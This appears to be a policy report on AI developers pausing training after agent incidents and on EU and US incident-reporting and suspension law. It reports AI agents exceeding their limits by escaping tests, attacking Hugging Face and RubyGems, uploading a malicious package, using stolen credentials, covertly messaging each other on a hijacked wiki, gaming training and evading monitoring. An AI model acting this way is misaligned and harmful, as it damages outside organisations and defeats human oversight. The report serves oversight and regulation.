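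Another test is to repeat the situations that went wrong. Earlier in 2026, before returning a model to internal use, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be minor. The company later used the July incident to build a test of whether models would attack surrounding systems when they could not solve a task. Without its product safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

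These conditions for a restart are useful, but they cover only failures that someone has already seen. The September model found a gap that the July tests did not cover.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes a broader condition, under which a company would need structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

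### Delay, cost and competition

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two pauses took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, though each stopped only some of the company's work. The largest run was on hold for longer than the first pause.

The delay to products seems to have been modest. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, and its head of safety systems explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent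 at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI based that decision on the model's test results and might have made it without a pause.

OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, the company could therefore run about a sixth less of the monitored work. It has not disclosed what share of all its computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown, but a spokesperson said it would not pass the cost on to customers. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the July attack at $4 million to $15 million, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Even the higher figure is small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI has committed to infrastructure.

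The more serious drawback is that a rival can keep training during a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long delay harder for either to accept. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that how long the caution lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone, so not pausing might also have slowed the company.

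A joint pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed one with staff in September, but getting rivals to agree is difficult. An agreement may also be legally risky, since TechSpot reports that the leading companies' calls to slow down had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

A pause mostly benefits people outside the developer. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The developer's interests differ more from everyone else's during training and testing than after a model is released, because the people harmed are not customers who could leave.

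### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic also had test incidents that summer and was widely reported to have decided against pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* gives its main reason. In a 186-page risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the company followed the safeguards it described. It also argued that its security had not failed, because an outside testing partner had left an internet connection open by mistake and the models didn't have to break out of anything.

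Anthropic differed less from OpenAI than it had appeared to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discloses that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic had rejected a general pause on its most capable models, but OpenAI's August pause was not general either.

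Before restarting, Anthropic added a detector that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also set rules for outside testers, who must by default keep the test environment off the internet and check this before every evaluation. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access, because a model that finds this is false may conclude that nothing around it is real. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk tasks stayed off until someone could review them by hand.

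Anthropic had also made earlier stops voluntarily. In February it noticed a model learning to trick its training process, threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. The company suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. Experimental evidence gives this some support, since a model it deliberately trained on faulty tasks attacked simulated outside systems, while its public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

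In September, Anthropic took a more serious view of its incidents. Its first search had covered about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It later realised that it had missed some records and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no further cases as severe. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database.

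Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed that real targets were part of a simulation. It now attributes them partly to the models themselves, which interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

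This weakens the case that Anthropic made in August. Stopping one kind of test is an appropriate response to one partner's configuration mistake, but if the fault is in the model, it may appear elsewhere. Anthropic replies that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, that the models never tried to hide what they did, and that the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Those are good reasons to leave released models running, but they are less convincing for unreleased models, which often run without these safeguards.

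### Checking a restart from outside

OpenAI decided when to pause, set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself that it had met them. When it announced its new protocols on 18 August, it had not yet published a full account of the July attack, and Forlini pointed out that this made it hard to tell whether the protocols were adequate. OpenAI had published that account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, by 26 August, two days before it restarted its largest run. In it, the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

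OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help review the July incident, and the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. METR and Redwood had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified those fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

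An outside check before the restart would have been more useful, and it could have been quick because the evaluators could have repeated their own attacks. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate its four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. That includes access to employees who may share confidential information. But METR is investigating what happened, and Anthropic had already resumed most of the paused work.

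Critics also objected to how late OpenAI disclosed incidents. In June, one of its agents got round restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website, but the authorities heard about it only in September. TechRadar criticised the company for keeping quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki forum. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour during training. The company was also slow to announce that training had resumed on 1 October, which the public learned only on 23 October.

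A developer can tell a website's owner that one of its models has broken in, or announce that it has stopped training, before it has an explanation. Australian officials could have checked their own records in June without knowing why the agent had acted as it did. Reporting early does risk giving a wrong explanation. Anthropic had to correct its first one, and blamed the mistake partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

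## Reporting duties and powers to suspend in EU and US law

Some legal standards for reporting AI incidents existed in 2026, but they mostly cover released systems and harm that has already happened. When critics objected that year that OpenAI disclosed incidents late, the company replied that nobody had a clear standard for reporting them. The laws also differ on who may stop a system. The EU AI Act requires reports and lets authorities restrict or recall systems. California and New York require reports, but their new AI laws do not let any official suspend a model. The AI Regulator Act, which two US senators proposed in September 2026, would create a federal commission that could pause a model's public distribution for up to six months.

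### Reports on high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, must report any *serious incident* to the authorities of the country where it happened. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident mainly requires actual harm and leaves out near misses.

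| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the law that harms people across several EU countries | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under the text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects the system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is sensible because investigators may never prove a single cause. The time can also run from the day the organisation using the system becomes aware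 of the incident, so a bank that takes a week to pass on a complaint could use up nearly half of its supplier's 15 days.

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If both sides use all their time, official action comes 17 days after a death and 22 days after most other serious incidents. California also took 22 days to suspend Cruise. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) says one purpose of the reports is to allow timely corrective measures, but a popular system can do a lot of harm in the 15 days allowed for reporting most serious incidents. At the rate researchers estimated for Grok in January 2026, a system would produce three to four million sexualised images in that time.

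Medical devices have their own reporting law, so Article 73 only requires their makers to report breaches of fundamental rights. If a sepsis alert counted as a medical device, its supplier would report a case missed at a European hospital under the device rules.

None of this has much practical effect yet. Article 73 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

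### Repairing a system without destroying the evidence

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay and take corrective action, but the quickest repair may remove the fault before its cause is known. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider therefore may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. It does not need their permission or have to wait for a reply.

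Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly stops payments to disabled claimants. Engineers could change a threshold, retrain the model on corrected data and alter which records it uses. If they do all three on the only copy, payments may resume that afternoon, but nobody can later tell which part was at fault or whether other agencies have the same problem. If they first save the model, the settings and the logs, and email the authority, the repair starts perhaps an hour later. At the illustrative rate of 100 units a day, that hour adds about 4 units of harm.

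Software is easier to preserve than a crashed aircraft because it is easy to copy exactly. But a provider that built its product on another company's hosted model can't save a copy of that model, and the host may update or retire it during the investigation. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, advises companies to include measures for preserving evidence in their incident plans.

It is less clear whether the rule covers an emergency repair, because the text restricts investigations that alter the system, and a patch meant to stop harm is not obviously an investigation. A provider can avoid the question by suspending or restricting the system, which leaves the faulty version intact, and informing the authority before repairing anything. The Act therefore gives providers a slight reason to suspend a system rather than patch it immediately.

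### Orders from national authorities

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. It must then inform the Commission and the other EU countries, and the ban or restriction stands unless one of them objects within three months.

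This is much slower than the data protection order that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy within a day. An authority can move faster when a product presents a serious risk. The EU's general product rules, which Article 73 refers to, then require a ban, withdrawal or recall if nothing else will remove the risk. In an urgent case, the authority can act before hearing from the company.

Article 79 is not limited to high-risk systems, so national authorities can probably use it already. However, they normally have to find a breach of the Act, and most of the duties that a faulty hiring tool might breach do not apply until December 2027. They could act more easily against a nudification app, because the ban on such apps already applies.

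### General-purpose models

The Commission itself, acting through its AI Office, regulates general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 55 covers the most capable of these, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*. Since August 2025 their developers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay", with no set number of days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 55 has no equivalent of the ban on altering a system before telling the authorities. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only Article 73, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

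The voluntary Code of Practice supplies the missing deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They should include data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident, but the Code sets no deadline for a near miss on its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable damage.

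The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it test a model or have others test it. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

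*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the same fines apply to incomplete or misleading answers. A company in Cruise's position would therefore have a strong financial reason to mention the worst part of an incident.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the wording is looser for the most drastic measures (restriction, withdrawal or recall), which need only be necessary and appropriate. EU courts would still expect the Commission to show that a milder measure would not have worked.

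The AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" and to reserve its formal powers for concerns that the dialogue does not resolve, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. Before using Article 93, the Office can also open a more formal dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The result would resemble Italy's conditions for ChatGPT, except that the service would stay available during the talks. The Office has few staff for this work. In July, The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that was about to receive the new powers.

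### The first four months of enforcement

The first cases concerned OpenAI. The company reported its models' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*.

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers in Graz, Austria, and used it to pass messages to one another. They left about 18,000 messages, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). Outside researchers found the messages, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Two days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he would not say when it arrived. The date matters because Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders knew about the takeover weeks before they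 disclosed it.

OpenAI probably did report the wiki incident, because The Next Web and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) both present Regnier's statement as an answer about the wiki. Euractiv said on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, but may have thought Regnier was referring to the earlier report on Hugging Face.

The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the library in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing to report, because even a failed attack would be only a near miss. But the company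 made this judgement alone, and the AI Office could not check it until someone else published the evidence.

The researchers published on 11 September, and at that day's press briefing Regnier said that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This accurately described Article 93, but the Commission was still asking questions. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 developers, most of which were not already talking to the AI Office, according to Cornelißen.

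OpenAI and Anthropic had been handing over documents voluntarily. By mid-October the Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work on 16 November. By early December, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had announced no order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

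The AI Act may give the Commission no power over these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI has said it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not cover an agent that attacked real companies. But that clause seems to have been written for planned trials rather than unplanned attacks like these.

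*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may fall outside the Act. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a purely internal model. A similar attack by an unreleased model alone would be harder to bring under Article 55.

### California and New York

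California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, share a definition of a *critical safety incident*. It has four categories:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
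- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they conclude that one has occurred.

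Only the last category can include a near miss, and its conditions are hard to meet. Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply them to the Hugging Face attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The models got past their restrictions and used stolen information to complete a test. This might count as deceiving OpenAI, or the models might just have used every means available. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so OpenAI had arguably not designed it to provoke deception. The hardest condition is the higher risk of catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack under these laws.

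They mainly object that a developer has to decide whether its model practised deception before it knows whether to file a report, although reports are meant to help others find that out. Even a compulsory report need contain little more than a date and a short summary. They would instead make reporting depend on whether an event reveals something unexpected, such as a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard. Severe cases would require a quick notice, and periodic reports would cover most of the rest.

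As drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would make a developer's loss of control over a model reportable even if nobody was injured.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets the state suspend a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, and in California the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version follows California's approach. An attorney general could still ask a court to stop a product under another law, such as consumer protection law, but would have to prove a breach of that law.

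California could suspend Cruise immediately because the state requires companies to have a permit to run driverless cars. Nobody needs a permit to release a language model, so officials who receive an alarming report about one have no permit to suspend.

### The AI Regulator Act

The bill by Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch would create a Federal Digital Commission to assess the most advanced models and certify them before release, according to Quasa's *AI Regulator Act* (2026). If a model could cause a catastrophe and lacked adequate safeguards, the commission could pause its public distribution for up to six months or until the safeguards were in place. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents. A company that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to 15% of its worldwide revenue for the previous year, five times the EU's maximum percentage for general-purpose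 models.

Bennet said that the commission's role would be to "act before serious harm occurs". The bill is only a proposal, and no US agency has this power today. Granting it would be a major change, because the federal government has so far used only export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

Quasa reads the phrase about six months as a maximum, with the pause ending sooner if the developer adds safeguards. The phrase could also mean that the pause can continue until the safeguards exist, which would leave it with no fixed end, like the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. The difference would matter a great deal to a developer with a model that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

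The power is also designed around a model's release date. Delaying a model that nobody uses yet mostly hurts its developer, but pausing one already in use would also hurt the hospitals and software firms that depend on it. Pausing public distribution would not stop dangerous training or testing inside the company.

A legal power to stop a model also requires a developer that can carry out the order. Tech Policy Press reports that US lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to build in mechanisms for suspending or shutting down their models when risks are severe. OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September suggests that regulators should also ask developers to test these mechanisms regularly.

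### A proposal that counts near misses

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes deciding in advance what would count as an incident. Before releasing a leading model, a developer would write a *national security case*, which is a safety case about threats to national security. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot meaningfully help an amateur attack a power grid. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, whether or not it did any harm.

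If the developer discovered somebody using the model to plan an attack on a substation, it would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate an emergency response if necessary and investigate with extensive access to the model. It could then require all relevant developers to change their safety procedures.

Ortega takes these ideas from industries where accidents can kill thousands of people. US nuclear plants must report some failures of backup equipment even if nobody needed it at the time. In 2024 one operator reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of service for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories have 24 hours to report an organism's escape from containment, including a spill that makes nobody ill.

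The definition would probably have covered the agents' behaviour on RubyGems if OpenAI had claimed that its released models would not attack outside systems. It also lets staff check an event against a document instead of guessing whether the event "could plausibly" lead to a disaster, which is the OECD's wording for a hazard.

Ortega acknowledges that developers would have reason to make as few claims as possible, since each claim creates more events to report. As a remedy, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims are harder to evade, but they bring back some of the vagueness the proposal was meant to remove. Ortega does not say how much evidence it would take to weaken a claim.

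The proposal covers only released models, though Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. It is also unclear whether the agency could order a developer to switch off its model, a question a regulator would face immediately. The agency would "contain" an incident, but the examples are about repairing the damage, such as restoring electricity or speeding up vaccine production.

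### One incident under each law

Suppose that in February 2027 an American developer sells a general-purpose model in the EU and the US. A customer asks an agent running on the model to fix a billing fault at a water company. The agent breaks into the company's control network and changes the settings of a pump. An engineer notices and reverses the change before anyone loses water. In a worse version, the supply fails for a day and a dialysis patient dies.

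| Law or proposal | Report after the near miss | Report after the death | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | AI Office within 5 days, because of the break-in | AI Office within 5 days for the break-in and 10 for the death | The Commission, in the EU |
| SB 53 | None | A California authority within 15 days, or 24 hours if other lives are in imminent danger | Nobody |
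| RAISE Act | None | New York State within 72 hours | Nobody |
| AI Regulator Act, if passed | Depends on how the commission defines a serious incident | The commission | The commission, for up to six months |
| Ortega's proposal, if adopted | Government agency within 24 hours, if the break-in weakens a claim | The same | Unclear |

The developer and the water company know first, and either can act at once. The water company can disconnect the agent. The developer can suspend the model for everyone or block agents from industrial control systems, which would probably be enough. If the incident happens in Europe, a separate EU law may also require the water company to warn its national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours. The authority would learn that somebody had got into the network, but might not learn which model was responsible or how many other companies use it.

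In Europe, the AI Office learns of the near miss only because the agent broke in. If the customer had mistakenly given the agent a password to the control network, the same change to the pump would have involved no obvious breach, and even a developer that had signed the Code could reasonably decide not to report it. A developer that hadn't signed could argue that there was no serious incident, whether or not the agent broke in.

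California's officials would not hear about the near miss. After the death, they could receive a report but could not restrict the model themselves. They would have to persuade the developer to suspend it, sue under another law or alert the federal government. An order from the Commission would restrict the model only in the EU.

In a third version, the agent runs on an unreleased model that escapes from a test, as happened with Hugging Face. The EU's power to act is in dispute here, California's definition probably doesn't apply unless somebody is hurt, and pausing public distribution has no effect because the model hasn't been released. The developer is the only party that can clearly stop the model, and it may be the only one that knows about it.

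### Safeguards against a mistaken suspension

A power to suspend also needs limits, because regulators who act on early evidence will sometimes be wrong. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such power, which leaves the two procedures in the AI Act and the proposed federal commission to compare.

| Test | National authorities in the EU | European Commission | AI Regulator Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 15 working days for the company to act first, or less in an emergency | No deadline | No deadline reported |
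| Evidence | Usually a finding that the system breaks the Act | The measure must be necessary and appropriate | A potential catastrophe and inadequate safeguards |
| Hearing | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent | The same | The commission could hold hearings |
| Appeal | National courts | EU courts | Probably federal courts, under general administrative law |
| Time limit | None | None | Six months, or until safeguards exist |
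| Compensation | None | None | None reported |

Ten working days is a fair time for a company to respond when the harm is slow or uncertain, but it is far too long when a model is attacking water companies. The EU's exception for urgent cases handles this reasonably well, because an authority can act before the hearing but must then hold one as soon as possible and review its decision. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 offered Anthropic no comparable hearing or review.

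More severe measures should require stronger evidence. The AI Regulator Act's test makes sense for a pause of a few days, but it is a weak basis for the full six months, which is about ten times as long as Fable 5 was offline and could take up much of a model's commercial life. The commission could be limited to two weeks at first and required to produce new evidence for each extension. Neither EU procedure requires the regulator to justify a restriction again after a set period, so the company has to ask for it to be lifted.

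A right to appeal protects a company less well than an expiry date on the suspension. A court in Rome took more than a year to rule on Italy's fine against OpenAI, and by then the four-week block was long over. Courts can decide urgent requests faster, but judges are often reluctant to overrule a safety agency on technical evidence they have only just seen. A company that wins after six months gets a useful precedent but may recover very few of its customers.

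None of these designs compensates a company for a suspension that proves groundless. Even a good decision rule produces false alarms, and each one imposes a loss on a single company and its customers for the benefit of everyone else. Compensation would spread that loss and might make developers less afraid to report near misses. But if the agency had to pay from its own budget, it would be slower to act and less willing to admit a mistake. One compromise is to pay nothing for the first week or two, so that cost doesn't deter emergency action, and to compensate only for any further time that the evidence did not justify.
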